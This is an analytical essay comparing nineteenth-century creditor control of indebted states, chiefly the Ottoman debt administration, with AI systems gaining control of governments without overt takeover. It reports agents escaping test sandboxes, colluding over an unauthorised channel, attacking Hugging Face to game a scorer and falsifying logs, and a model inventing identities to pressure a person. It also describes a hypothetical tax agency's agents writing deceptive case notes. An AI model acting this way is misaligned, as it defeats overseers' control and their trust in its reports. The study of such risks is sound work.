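# Informal financial empire as a model for AI control without overt takeover

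## Informal empire, creditor control and the comparison with AI

Informal empire is the control of another country's policy through trade, finance and pressure, without annexing or governing it. Formal empire is rule by annexation, protectorate or occupation. In the later nineteenth century, the Ottoman Empire, Egypt, Greece and other states came under a financial form of informal empire. They borrowed more from investors in London, Paris and elsewhere than they could repay, then let the lenders' representatives supervise or collect part of their taxes. The monarchies survived and their ministers kept issuing decrees, but not every ruler kept his throne. In 1879, under British and French pressure, the Ottoman sultan deposed Ismail, the khedive (hereditary ruler) of Egypt, and Ismail's son succeeded him. These states kept nominal sovereignty, which is the legal standing and offices of an independent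 government, regardless of how much real power remains.

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describe a similar future, in which AI systems come to decide how human societies run while governments, laws and elections stay in place. How useful the history of creditor control is for thinking about that future depends first on what "empire" means, and then on how the control worked.

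### What counts as informal empire

The term "informal empire" owes its standing to *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953), in which Gallagher and Robinson objected that historians had studied only the colonies. They compared this to judging an iceberg by the part above water. Between 1815 and 1880, they noted, Britain built up an estimated £1,187 million in credit abroad, no more than a sixth of it in the formal empire. They also examined what British governments did in places they declined to rule. In southern Africa, for example, Britain left the inland Boer republics formally alone from 1852 to 1877 but kept them away from the coast, so that they depended on British ports.

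For Gallagher and Robinson, formal and informal empire differ in degree, not in kind, and a region can move from one to the other. India passed from informal to formal association with Britain and, after the Second World War, back again. A region's position depended on its economic value, the strength of its political structure, its rulers' readiness to collaborate, its society's ability to absorb economic change without outside control, how far Britain could intervene politically, and how much rival European powers would tolerate. Strong states could stay out of the arrangement altogether. In the United States, for example, industrial interests won tariffs in spite of British investors. Gallagher and Robinson describe British policy as extending control "informally if possible and formally if necessary". Britain considered annexation only where informal means no longer protected its interests.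 They cite Egypt, which Britain occupied in 1882, as a case where an informal strategy misfired.

Historians have disagreed over the term ever since. D. C. M. Platt attacked the evidence for a mid-Victorian imperialism of free trade, and Andrew Thompson once called Britain's informal empire in Argentina essentially a myth, though he later granted that the idea was still worth debating. Attard (2022) traces the dispute in *Informal Empire* and finds that it was always fundamentally about definitions. The critics doubted that one word could usefully cover both a conquered province and a country that merely traded heavily with Britain. A. G. Hopkins concluded that historians of empire can no longer do without the concept, but that its usefulness is limited.

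This objection is strongest where the only sign of control is a large volume of trade or a friendly local elite. Creditor control is easier to identify because it left decrees, payrolls and lists of pledged taxes. But calling it informal empire stretches the term in another way. Gallagher and Robinson wrote about one state with one foreign policy, whereas the bondholders were private investors from several countries, whose governments backed them unevenly and for their own reasons.

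### From foreign loan to creditor commission

The years from the 1870s to 1914 were the high point of nineteenth-century capital movement, according to Ottoman History Podcast's *Ottoman Encounters with Global Capital* (2016), an interview with the economic historian Coşkun Tunçer, and banks stood between the Ottoman government and its foreign lenders. A government in this position wanted money for an army, a railway or a war sooner than its taxes could provide it. A bank offered to sell its bonds abroad, and investors who doubted the borrower paid less than the face value. If a government issued bonds with a face value of 100, paying 5 a year, and investors gave 60 for them, it received 60 minus the bank's commission. It paid 8.3 per cent interest on the 60 and still owed the full 100 at the end. If it then borrowed again to pay the interest on earlier bonds, its debt grew without funding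 anything new. A lost war or a panic on the lending markets was then enough to make it default.

Tunçer (2015), in *Sovereign Debt and International Financial Control*, follows this spiral to default in the Ottoman Empire (1875), Egypt (1876), Greece (1893) and Serbia (1895). No court could seize a sovereign's treasury for the bondholders, but they could try to keep the defaulter from raising new loans, which it usually needed badly. In the settlements, the lenders eased the terms of the old debt or opened the way to fresh credit. In return, the government gave them assigned revenues (income from particular taxes or monopolies, pledged to creditors and paid to them before the treasury) and accepted a creditor commission (a body representing foreign lenders that supervises or collects a debtor state's revenue).

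Greece accepted that bargain only after bankruptcy and a lost war. In 1893 more than half of its revenue went on servicing loans, and the government declared itself bankrupt. Years of negotiation produced nothing. Then Greece lost a war with the Ottoman Empire in 1897 and owed an indemnity of 4 million Ottoman liras that it could not pay. The European powers guaranteed a new loan of 151.3 million francs. In return, Greece had to accept a six-member commission with a claim on the salt and match monopolies, the tobacco tax, stamp duties and customs from the port of Piraeus.

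| State | Default | Commission or debt administration | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | By 1869 | 1869 | French protectorate, 1881 |
| Egypt | 1876 | 1876 | British occupation, 1882, with the khedive still in office |
| Ottoman Empire | 1875–76 | 1881 | No creditor occupation; the administration was still collecting in 1914 |
| Greece | 1893 | 1898 | Independence kept; the commission stayed into the 1930s |
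| Morocco | None; a consolidating loan | 1904 | French protectorate, 1912 |

Three of the five states ended under French or British rule. All three are in North Africa, where France and Britain had strategic reasons, apart from the debt, for wanting control, so we cannot use these cases to separate the effect of debt from that of rivalry between powers. The chapter titles in Tunçer (2015) associate Egypt with military conquest, the Ottoman Empire with cooperation and Greece with resistance. *Leveraging Foreign Control* (Tuncer, 2020), a later study of the Ottoman case, attributes the extent and success of foreign control to the interaction between global politics and the debtor's own political and fiscal institutions. Heavy foreign borrowing did not always lead to a commission. Romania borrowed on the same markets as its Balkan neighbours and never conceded one.

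### Losing influence to AI without a seizure of power

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments, with little or no human checking along the way. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Much of the writing on AI risk describes an overt takeover, in which misaligned agents behave well until they are strong enough and then seize power by force or by plainly illegal means.

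Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces human participation, without any seizure of power.

1. People live inside large systems (economies, governments, cultures) which they influence and which shape their lives in turn. At present these systems serve human wants fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
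2. Two things keep them that way. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems need human labour and thought in order to run at all. Kulveit and colleagues think that people underrate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
3. As AI takes over the labour and the thinking, both safeguards weaken. Workers whom a machine can replace have less to gain from a strike and less money to spend, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
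4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies turn economic power into favourable regulation, which brings them more economic power. If the state steps in and hands out the wealth that AI produces, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.
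6. If the systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

The paper examines three ways governments depend on citizens: taxes, the police and army, and the law. Soldiers can refuse orders, and officials apply rules with some discretion. AI systems that took over these jobs would remove both checks. In the milder of the two futures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime falls, services improve, and "humans would nominally maintain sovereignty". Politicians still pass laws, but they rely on AI systems to recommend and draft them and to explain existing ones. Elections continue, but their results have less and less effect on what the state does. In the harsher future, the state treats its citizens as a nuisance to manage.

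AI could gain this kind of control without anyone wanting it to. Firms adopt AI because their competitors do, and governments adopt it because rival states do. Each AI system may do exactly what its user asked.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, because the loss of economic leverage matters much less if elections and courts can hold a state to account by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues offer evidence from rentier states, which live on oil or other outside income and so depend less on their taxpayers, but this evidence supports the claim only in part. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that existing institutions can survive a good deal of fiscal independence. But every oil state so far has still needed human soldiers and clerks, so none is a test of the full claim.

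Creditor control resembles the milder future in that government offices remained in place while power moved elsewhere. But creditor control had an identifiable party behind it, since the bondholders knew what the state owed them and a commission acted on their behalf. The history is therefore a poor match for a drift that nobody directs, and a better one for an AI system, or a company behind one, with its own aims.

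### The comparison as an argument

The comparison claims that control of revenue, indispensable administration and intact formal sovereignty together yield a control that can later harden. In steps:

1. An outside party that collects or allocates a large share of a government's revenue can limit what that government does. The Ottoman debt administration is the main historical test (*Control of revenue*), and present-day lenders and supervisors supply another (*Modern fiscal oversight and the threat to cut off funds*).
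2. An outside party that does a necessary job well becomes hard to dismiss, because the exit cost rises: what it costs, in money, time and lost services, to stop relying on an outside administrator or system. Whether people came to welcome the creditors' officials bears on this premise (*Competent administration and welcomed dependence*).
3. While a government keeps nominal sovereignty, the transfer of power provokes less resistance than annexation would. The test is how much the debtor governments could still decide (*Formal authority without real control*).
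4. A party that holds all three advantages therefore controls policy wherever its interests are at stake, with no overt takeover.
5. Such control can harden, either because the outside party answers resistance with force (*When resistance led to occupation*) or because its demands have no natural limit (*Limited claims of bondholders and open-ended goals of AI*).
6. AI systems could come to hold the same three advantages. Whether this is plausible depends on who would be holding them, a company or the system itself (*Control by AI companies and control by misaligned AI*).
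7. So AI systems could control a society whose government, laws and elections remain in place, and that control could harden.

The fourth step does not strictly follow from the first three. Creditors were also backed by European governments with navies and by a capital market that a defaulter could not easily do without. A misaligned AI has no navy or treaty rights, so a determined government could overrule it unless the AI had some sanction of its own, such as withdrawing a service that the country cannot run without. Step 4 also assumes that the outside parties act together (*Rivalry among creditors and among AI systems*) and that officials and taxpayers keep complying (*Withholding human cooperation*). The fifth step is also much less threatening if debtors regularly regained control of their finances (*How debtor states regained control*). The table above supports only the wording "can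 harden".

Step 6 also obscures a difference in how control begins. Creditors gained their place through a default, when the debtor was weak and they had a legal claim. An AI system has no debt to collect and would more likely gain its place by delegation, as a finance ministry gave it responsibility for forecasts, then fraud checks, then the approval of payments. The ministry would choose each stage itself, without a crisis and perhaps without much debate, which could make the change easier to reverse early on but harder to notice.

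### Conquest and other precedents

Writers on AI risk have more often used conquest as a model. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, examines three early sixteenth-century campaigns. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had taken ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean's trade, usually fighting with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo infers that a small force can sometimes take over a large region quickly, even with a tiny share of the resources, only a modest lead in technology and cunning, little prior knowledge of the place, and quarrels within its own ranks. An AI system might therefore not need overwhelming superiority either. He says he is not a historian and that three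 cases prove nothing about AI. He first added a caveat about the role of disease and disorder, then withdrew it after reading more.

Conquerors, like creditors, sometimes ruled through local governments. Cortés held the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled the capital through him, and the Spaniards in Peru governed for a time through a puppet Inca. Kokotajlo accordingly imagines AI advisers who help one human faction defeat another and end up as the actual rulers. But the puppets were a short stage in a war, and the people they ruled rebelled within months or a few years. The creditor commissions operated for decades, mostly through routine tax collection, under agreements signed by the debtor governments. The conquests are evidence about how little strength a takeover may need, but the debt commissions are more relevant to whether control can last without one.

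*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller, 2026) is much broader, pairing thirteen risks from superintelligent AI with precedents that range from mercenary armies to parasitic fungi. Three of the precedents come close to creditor control. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and acquired an army, tax revenues and courts in India long before the British state formally ruled there. Large banks become so central to payments and credit that governments rescue them instead of closing them. The third is the indebted late Ottoman Empire, which the European powers kept refinancing because they feared its collapse. Miller likens the empire to a dangerous AI system that nobody dares to switch off, whereas in the creditor comparison the empire stands for human society and its creditors stand for the AI.

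None of these three works develops the comparison with creditor control. Kulveit and colleagues come closest, discussing rentier states and humans who are only nominally sovereign, but they do not discuss foreign debt. Someone else writing on AI risk may well have made the comparison already.

Miller's catalogue is a list of disasters, so we can learn little from it about how often the same beginnings did not lead to disaster. When a reader raised this point, Miller agreed that the essay would have been stronger if it had included successful defences. An account of creditor control that covered Egypt but left out Greece and Romania would have the same selection problem.

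## Control by AI companies and control by misaligned AI

Each creditor commission served bondholders who wanted their interest paid. If AI systems came to run a government's finances, they could serve the AI provider (the company that owns and runs them) or the state behind that company. A misaligned AI could instead serve its own goals, working against both its provider and its users. The systems could also serve no one in particular, as in gradual disempowerment, where institutions drift away from people's wishes because they no longer need people's work. A government might see the same symptoms in all three cases but need a different remedy for each.

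### One tax agency, three explanations

Suppose a country hires one foreign company to supply AI agents for its tax agency. The agents estimate what each taxpayer owes, choose whom to audit, and approve refunds and other payments. Parliament still sets the rates, the courts hear appeals, and a minister signs the annual report, but most of the inspectors have left. After some years, a newspaper finds that the large firms in one industry pay surprisingly little tax.

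The company may have arranged it. Its managers might have told the agents to treat the company's best customers leniently, or hinted to the minister that the service would be hard to guarantee if parliament regulated AI firms.

Or the company may be as surprised as the newspaper, and no manager or official may have wanted the low assessments. Perhaps training rewarded the agents for closing cases without a dispute. Large firms tend to dispute their assessments, so the agents would have learned to give them low ones and to write case notes that make the figures look sound.

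Or every assessment may be correct, but the large firms use their own AI systems to stay just within each rule, the ministry uses agents to draft the rules, and nobody left at the ministry can explain to a parliamentary committee why the tax code favours that industry.

| | Control by the provider | Control by misaligned agents | Drift that nobody directs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goals decide | Those of the company's owners and managers, or of its home government | The agents' own, which no person chose | Nobody's; the outcome comes from many separate choices |
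| Who could switch the system off | The company, its home government, or the tax agency if it can bear the exit cost | The company or the tax agency, if they notice in time and the agents cannot get round the switch | The tax agency could stop its own agents, but other offices and firms would carry on as before |
| What evidence would reveal it | Emails, contracts, instructions to the agents, witnesses | Assessments that break the law with no human instruction behind them; case notes that do not match the documents | Lawful assessments that few officials can explain; elections that change little |
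| What remedy fits | A new supplier, competition law, prosecution | Withdrawing or retraining the model; monitoring that the agents cannot alter | Laws and budgets that keep people in the work and the decisions |
| What a new supplier would change | It ends the old company's hold | It helps only if the new agents lack the fault | Nothing |

Two checks would largely distinguish these cases. Human inspectors could recompute a random sample of assessments from the firms' original documents. If the agents' figures match the law, the problem is the law and how it came to be written. If they do not match, investigators can look for a person who asked for the low figures. If they find nobody, the cause is either a misaligned system or an ordinary software error. If it is an error, the low figures stop once engineers correct it, whereas agents with a goal of their own might reach the same result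 another way. Both checks need inspectors who can assess a large firm by hand, and the agency in the example has let most of them go.

Changing supplier is the obvious response to all three, but it is expensive. The new company needs the old records, the rules and a long period of testing before it can safely pay anyone. If the old company was abusing its position, the change is worth the expense, although the new company could do the same unless the agency keeps several suppliers in competition (*Rivalry among creditors and among AI systems*). If the agents were misaligned, the benefit is uncertain, because the new company may have used similar training methods or may be reselling the same model under another name. It might also train its agents on the agency's past decisions, which would teach them that the low assessments were correct. If the assessments were lawful all along, a new supplier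 would keep making the same ones.

### The new East India Company

Several writers argue that AI companies would hold this power, and their usual precedent is the East India Company. Allison Stanger made the case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2025, and The Jackpot's *The AI Raj* reprints much of her essay. The Company's charter of 1600 let it trade, negotiate with local rulers and defend its business. By 1765 it was collecting the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, where about 20 million people lived. Stanger sees the same sequence, compressed into months, in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led early in the second Trump administration. Its staff were first given access to federal payment systems to look for waste. Within weeks, she writes, reports emerged that they could alter government databases. She argues that each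 gain in efficiency becomes the reason for handing over the next power, and that oversight comes too late because software changes overnight while a congressional inquiry takes months or years.

The grant of 1765 resembles creditor control in one respect, since the Mughal emperor kept his throne and formally gave the Company its right to collect revenue. But he did so after losing a war to the Company, which had its own army. Stanger also claims that the change was so gradual that few contemporaries noticed, which is doubtful. Maha Rafi Atal's introduction to the forum *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) recalls that Edmund Burke and Adam Smith were attacking corporate power as a parasite on the state, long before Parliament took India away from the Company.

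The forum asks whether the billionaires who own technology firms are becoming something like sovereigns. Atal describes their plans for company towns and private cities. Alina Utrata thinks these are old colonial ideas, and that what is new is "computer capture", where a firm controls or can turn off a computer system on which a state depends. A lobbyist has to persuade an official to act, but someone who controls the system can act without the official. Her foreign example is Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service. She writes that in 2022 he disabled Ukraine's access to it to thwart a planned counteroffensive. Her domestic example closely resembles the tax agency example above. According to court documents, people working for DOGE had "read-and-write" access to Treasury code that controls payments for Medicaid, social security and tax refunds. Many governments have also handed over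 such systems by contract. Amazon said in 2020 that its cloud service hosted more than 6,000 government agencies, and Indonesia has moved its entire immigration service to it.

Stanger and the forum's contributors all write about human owners. Utrata traces the problem to the way modern democracies charter firms whose members have no vote, and she looks to more democratic kinds of corporation for a solution. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, likewise objects that a small number of private firms are making the rules. Voting rights, charters and public consultation are sensible remedies for a company that serves its owners at the public's expense, but they would do little about AI agents that deceive the owners as well.

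Even if AI companies' owners are human, the East India Company's history offers limited reassurance to countries that depend on foreign firms. The historian William Dalrymple used the Company in August 2026 to argue that states can master corporations, as Common Dreams reported. About 40 per cent of members of Parliament held its shares, and at its peak it had more than 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as England's own forces, yet Britain took over its Indian possessions and its army after the Indian Rebellion of 1857. Indians were still ruled from London. A country whose tax agency runs on a foreign company's agents is in a similar position, since the government best placed to discipline that company is not its own. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler make the related point in the forum that rivalry between the United States and China is drawing technology firms into national strategy, so that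 they depend increasingly on their governments.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

An American order of June 2026 is an example of this. On 9 June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Both became unavailable three days later.

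According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government letter on 12 June that cited national security and ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company complied by cutting off everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive.

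Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the order was justified. The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. These claims come from a company defending its product, although Anthropic says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. According to InfoQ (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration wanted the problem fixed and the model back on general release as soon as possible.

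The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed this, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the suspension, with a new filter that Anthropic had developed closely with the government. The filter blocked the reported technique but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Foreign users had no part in the talks between Anthropic and the government. Switching to another American supplier would not necessarily have secured their access, because Washington had also asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

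Users lost fairly little, since few can have built anything essential on a model that had been public for three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Washington also asked nothing of the foreign governments whose citizens it cut off, whereas a creditor who withheld new loans wanted something in return, usually control of a particular tax. The Fable 5 order is good evidence that a foreign state can cut off an AI service within a day, but weak evidence that any state has used this power to direct another's policy. To direct policy this way, a state would have to attach a demand to the cut-off, and the service would have to matter as much as the payment of pensions.

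The AI did nothing to bring about or resist the suspension. People made every decision, and letters and public statements record most of them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several AI models, including an unreleased research model. It ran them as agents in isolated computer environments, with fewer safeguards than its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped these environments, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

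Three outside researchers, two from the AI testing organisation METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer, and they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds, and a few agents refused to take part. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

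The agents carried out the attack in pursuit of their own goals. OpenAI had set the tasks, but it did not want its own systems broken into, and its emails would contain no order to attack anyone. The case resembles, on a small scale, that of the tax agency with the deceptive case notes. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied also showed a clear interest in altering the logs of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the logs the researchers evaluated contained some successful falsification. The falsifications were all minor and aimed at the scorer, not human overseers, but an auditor who trusted the logs would still have got some things wrong.

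OpenAI staff could see signs of trouble well before the company acted. One internal team noticed the agents' unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know what those messages meant, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's alarms went off on the 19th, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day. It then began stopping the tests, and the shutdown worked once someone tried it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company was slower in a later case. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI detected an escape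 on 20 September within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested that claim.

There are good reasons to think the incident was not an attempt to take control of anything. The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI found that the tendency to break into systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the same kind of test ran with the instructions and software of its public product. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's claims, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important redactions. The incident still supports the narrower conclusion that agents can work together to pursue an aim their provider would reject and falsify some of the evidence, which matters for the tax agency.

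Leaving OpenAI would not necessarily protect a customer from such behaviour either. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists incidents at both leading American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented false identities during a British government test to press a real person into approving malicious software. Similar misconduct at two companies does not prove a common cause, but a tax agency that moved from one to the other would have little reason to trust the new agents until it had tested them itself.

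### How dependence on a provider could help a misaligned AI

The agents at OpenAI had to break into systems that were closed to them. But the government would give agents in a tax agency its files and the power to approve payments. A misaligned AI could use that position without attacking anything, and the agency would issue the decisions it shaped in the agency's own name.

Dependence would also make misaligned AI slower to stop. A minister who suspects the agents, but has no other way to pay refunds next month, has reason to wait for proof. The provider would hold most of that proof. Outside researchers studied the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited them in and shared more than a thousand transcripts. A foreign tax agency has no such access unless its contract provides for it, and a provider trying to sell shares may be slow to tell customers that its agents have been falsifying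 records. If the same model also runs customs, pensions and the central bank's payments, one fault would appear in all of them at once, and officials in each would be unable to help the others.

Yet a central provider is also a safeguard. Anthropic could withdraw a model from every customer in the world on the day the order came, and the same power would have protected users if the model had been deceiving them. A government might instead run the model on its own computers, where no foreign company or ministry can cut it off, but it would then have to replace the provider's monitoring and its ability to stop the agents remotely. The provider's own control is not guaranteed either. On 19 July, the day OpenAI's alarms went off, its agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

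## Control of revenue

The agents in the tax agency example decide how much money comes in and which payments go out. From the early 1880s until the First World War, the Ottoman Public Debt Administration did both for foreign bondholders. It administered a fixed list of taxes under a decree that specified who received the money and in what order, so historians can describe the extent of its control over revenue fairly precisely.

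### From default to debt administration

The Ottoman government took its first foreign loan in 1854, during the Crimean War, and from 1869 to 1874 it borrowed every year. In October 1875 it announced that it would stop paying full interest, and in 1876 it defaulted on nearly all its foreign loans. A lawyer speaking for British bondholders put the debt at £214.5 million and the government's yearly revenue at £21.7 million (Stolz 2021, *Impossible to provide an accurate estimate*).

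Local lenders gained control of some Ottoman taxes before foreign bondholders did. In November 1879 the government allowed the Imperial Ottoman Bank (a British and French consortium) and the financiers of Galata, Istanbul's banking quarter, to collect six revenues for ten years. Foreign bondholders protested because the government had already pledged some of these revenues to them. In 1878, after Russia had defeated the empire, the European powers meeting in Berlin had recommended an international commission to supervise its finances. Birdal argues in *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt* that the government settled with the bondholders chiefly to escape that commission, whose members would have answered to foreign states. The government also badly needed money; in 1881 even the palace cooks went on strike over unpaid wages.

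The government issued the settlement as a decree, the Decree of Muharrem, on 20 December 1881. The arrangement worked like this:

1. The negotiators settled halfway between the two sides' proposals. They reduced the defaulted debt from £252.8 million to £96.8 million and added a tenth for unpaid interest. That made £106.4 million, about 42 per cent of the old figure.
2. The government assigned the creditors its salt and tobacco monopolies, its taxes on stamps, spirits and fish, and the silk tithe of certain districts. It added the tribute from Bulgaria, the revenue of Eastern Rumelia and the surplus from Cyprus. It could not take any of these back until it had paid off the debt.
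3. A council of seven represented the creditors. France had two members, Britain and the Netherlands shared one, Germany, Austria and Italy had one each, and the seventh was Ottoman. Bondholders' associations and banks chose most of the foreign members, though many had close ties to their governments. The Ottoman government could send a commissioner to the meetings and inspect the books, but it could not interfere. Disputes went to arbitration.
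4. The council's own staff collected most of the taxes and counted as state officials while they did so. The council leased the tobacco monopoly to a company under the Imperial Ottoman Bank, which paid it a fixed sum each year.
5. The money went to the creditors' banks without passing through the treasury. The local lenders had first call on it, for 590,000 Ottoman liras a year (1.1 liras made a pound). Of the rest, 80 per cent paid interest, up to 4 per cent of the debt, and 20 per cent went to redeeming the bonds, up to 1 per cent.
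6. Anything beyond 5 per cent of the debt went back to the treasury. On a debt of 117 million liras, the treasury would see nothing until yearly receipts passed about 5.9 million.

The share of state income involved is less certain. Stolz puts it at about a quarter. Birdal writes in one place that the government gave up more than a third, but elsewhere puts receipts from the decree's assignments at 13 per cent of state revenue in 1903–4 and 17 per cent in 1911. Growth in other taxes may explain part of the gap. The later figures also leave out revenues that the government handed over as security for new loans. By 1912 the debt administration employed more people than the finance ministry.

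The creditors had a legal right to the salt revenue, but they still depended on Ottoman ships to protect it from smugglers. By some estimates, smugglers sold half as much salt as the government did. On the Black Sea coast they brought it in from Crimea, and the council asked the government to guard the shore, with little success. In 1892 the government sent cruisers to enforce a quarantine against cholera. The smugglers could not get past them, and salt revenue in the region rose by about half within a year.

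### A bad year in numbers

Paying creditors first mattered most when money was short. Suppose a state raises 100 a year. It has assigned taxes worth 30 to its creditors and owes them 20 a year. The creditors take their 20 and return 10, so the treasury keeps 80. If a war or a slump then cuts the yield of every tax by 40 per cent, the assigned taxes bring in 18, the creditors take all of it, and the treasury keeps 42. The creditors' income has fallen by 10 per cent and the treasury's by nearly half.

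More generally, if total revenue is R, the assigned share is a, and the yearly debt payment is D, the creditors receive the smaller of aR and D. In the example, they lose nothing until revenue falls below 20 ÷ 0.3, or about 67, when the treasury's share has fallen from 80 to 47. The creditors are protected by the extra 10 they collect and return in good years. If both sides had shared the loss in proportion when revenue fell to 60, the creditors would have received 12 and the treasury 48.

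The example simplifies the Ottoman case in two ways. First, taxes do not all fall together, since people still buy salt when the harvest fails. If the assigned taxes had stayed at 30 while total revenue fell to 60, the creditors would have received their full 20 and the treasury only 40. Second, the decree let interest rise and fall with receipts instead of fixing a payment like the 20 in the example, so the bondholders bore more of the loss in a bad year than the example suggests.

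This does limit a government, because the soldiers and clerks paid out of the 42 feel the loss first. But the creditors did not choose what the treasury cut. The empire fought five wars in the four decades after the decree, so it evidently kept a good deal of freedom to spend the rest of its revenue after losing the first claim on its salt tax.

### Who worked out what the empire owed

When holders of Ottoman bonds asked the British government for help in 1875, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Derby, told them that the government did not protect people who had chosen to invest in foreign loans. But at the Congress of Berlin in 1878, Britain and the other powers supported their claims. Stolz attributes part of the change to the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders, a London association founded in 1868. It built a large library on the finances of borrowing states, employed agents abroad, and used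 what it learned to argue that the Ottoman default was uniquely large and that British investors had borne much of the loss.

Neither figure was reliable. Some bonds had never sold, and others had sold far below their face value. Stock exchanges recorded where a bond changed hands, but this was weak evidence of the buyer's nationality because foreigners also bought in London. When the Statistical Society of London debated the question in 1878, its president thought it impossible to estimate accurately what the English held abroad.

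The size of the debt could depend heavily on how it was calculated. In 1876 the investor Haim Guedalla published tables that treated each loan as if the Ottomans had borrowed, at 6 per cent, only the money that had actually reached them. On that basis they would have owed £73,605 on the 1858 loan. Under the terms of the bonds they owed £3,728,351, about fifty times as much. Guedalla, who did not want to let the Ottomans off, held bonds without any special security. His tables suggested that rival bondholders, who did have security, had already made large profits.

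Bargaining settled the amount in 1881, but these calculations helped decide whose losses counted and who sat on the council. Italian bondholders, for instance, put a figure on their holdings and won a seat. British and French members took turns in the presidency. Stolz adds that the council also owed its existence to the rivalry of the powers and to the Ottoman defeat, and bookkeeping could not have substituted for either.

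### What governments got in return

Debtor governments gave up taxes in the hope of cheaper loans, and the Ottomans got them. Birdal calculates that interest, as a share of the money the government actually received, reached about 12 per cent on some loans before the default and was on average 5 percentage points lower after 1881. The gap between Ottoman and British government bond yields also narrowed, so falling interest rates across Europe cannot fully explain the drop. The council helped by publishing detailed accounts every year and by keeping the pledged money out of the government's reach. But the same decree had cut the debt by more than half, which would have made the empire a safer borrower even without a council, and the effect of the debt cut is hard to separate from the council's.

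Tunçer compares foreign financial control in four debtor states. Control reached furthest in Egypt, where it preceded Britain's takeover of the state's finances. In the Ottoman Empire, the council collected taxes and pressed for reforms. Serbia's administration, founded in 1895, mainly ran state monopolies. In Greece, an independent company collected the revenue, while the foreign commission supervised and concentrated on monetary discipline.

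To compare the effects on credit, Tunçer uses monthly bond prices and a statistical test to find when the gap between each country's bond yields and a safe borrower's shifted. He finds that foreign control restored credit best where the government cooperated or was too weak to object. In Greece, where politicians resisted and the commission had only a small role, foreign control made comparatively little difference.

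In his account, a government's cooperation depended on whom it had to please at home. The Ottoman and Egyptian rulers answered to no effective parliament and could impose heavy direct taxes on peasants' land and crops. Collecting taxes was expensive and unpopular, so they were willing to let foreigners do some of it in return for credit. The Ottoman sultan even gained a scapegoat, since tobacco growers protested against the company that ran the tobacco monopoly. Where parliaments had to consider farmers' votes, governments had already shifted from direct taxes to taxes on goods. Creditors wanted the revenue from these taxes, but the politicians depended on it.

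The explanation is plausible, but it rests on four countries, and Egypt was under occupation for most of the period. If it is right, the governments most willing to hand tax collection to an outside AI system would be those least accountable to their citizens, and they could blame the system for unpopular assessments. Tunçer also finds that the better foreign control restored a state's credit, the more it slowed the state in building a strong central tax system. Similarly, a ministry whose AI agents collect taxes well has little reason to train inspectors.

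### AI agents as tax collectors

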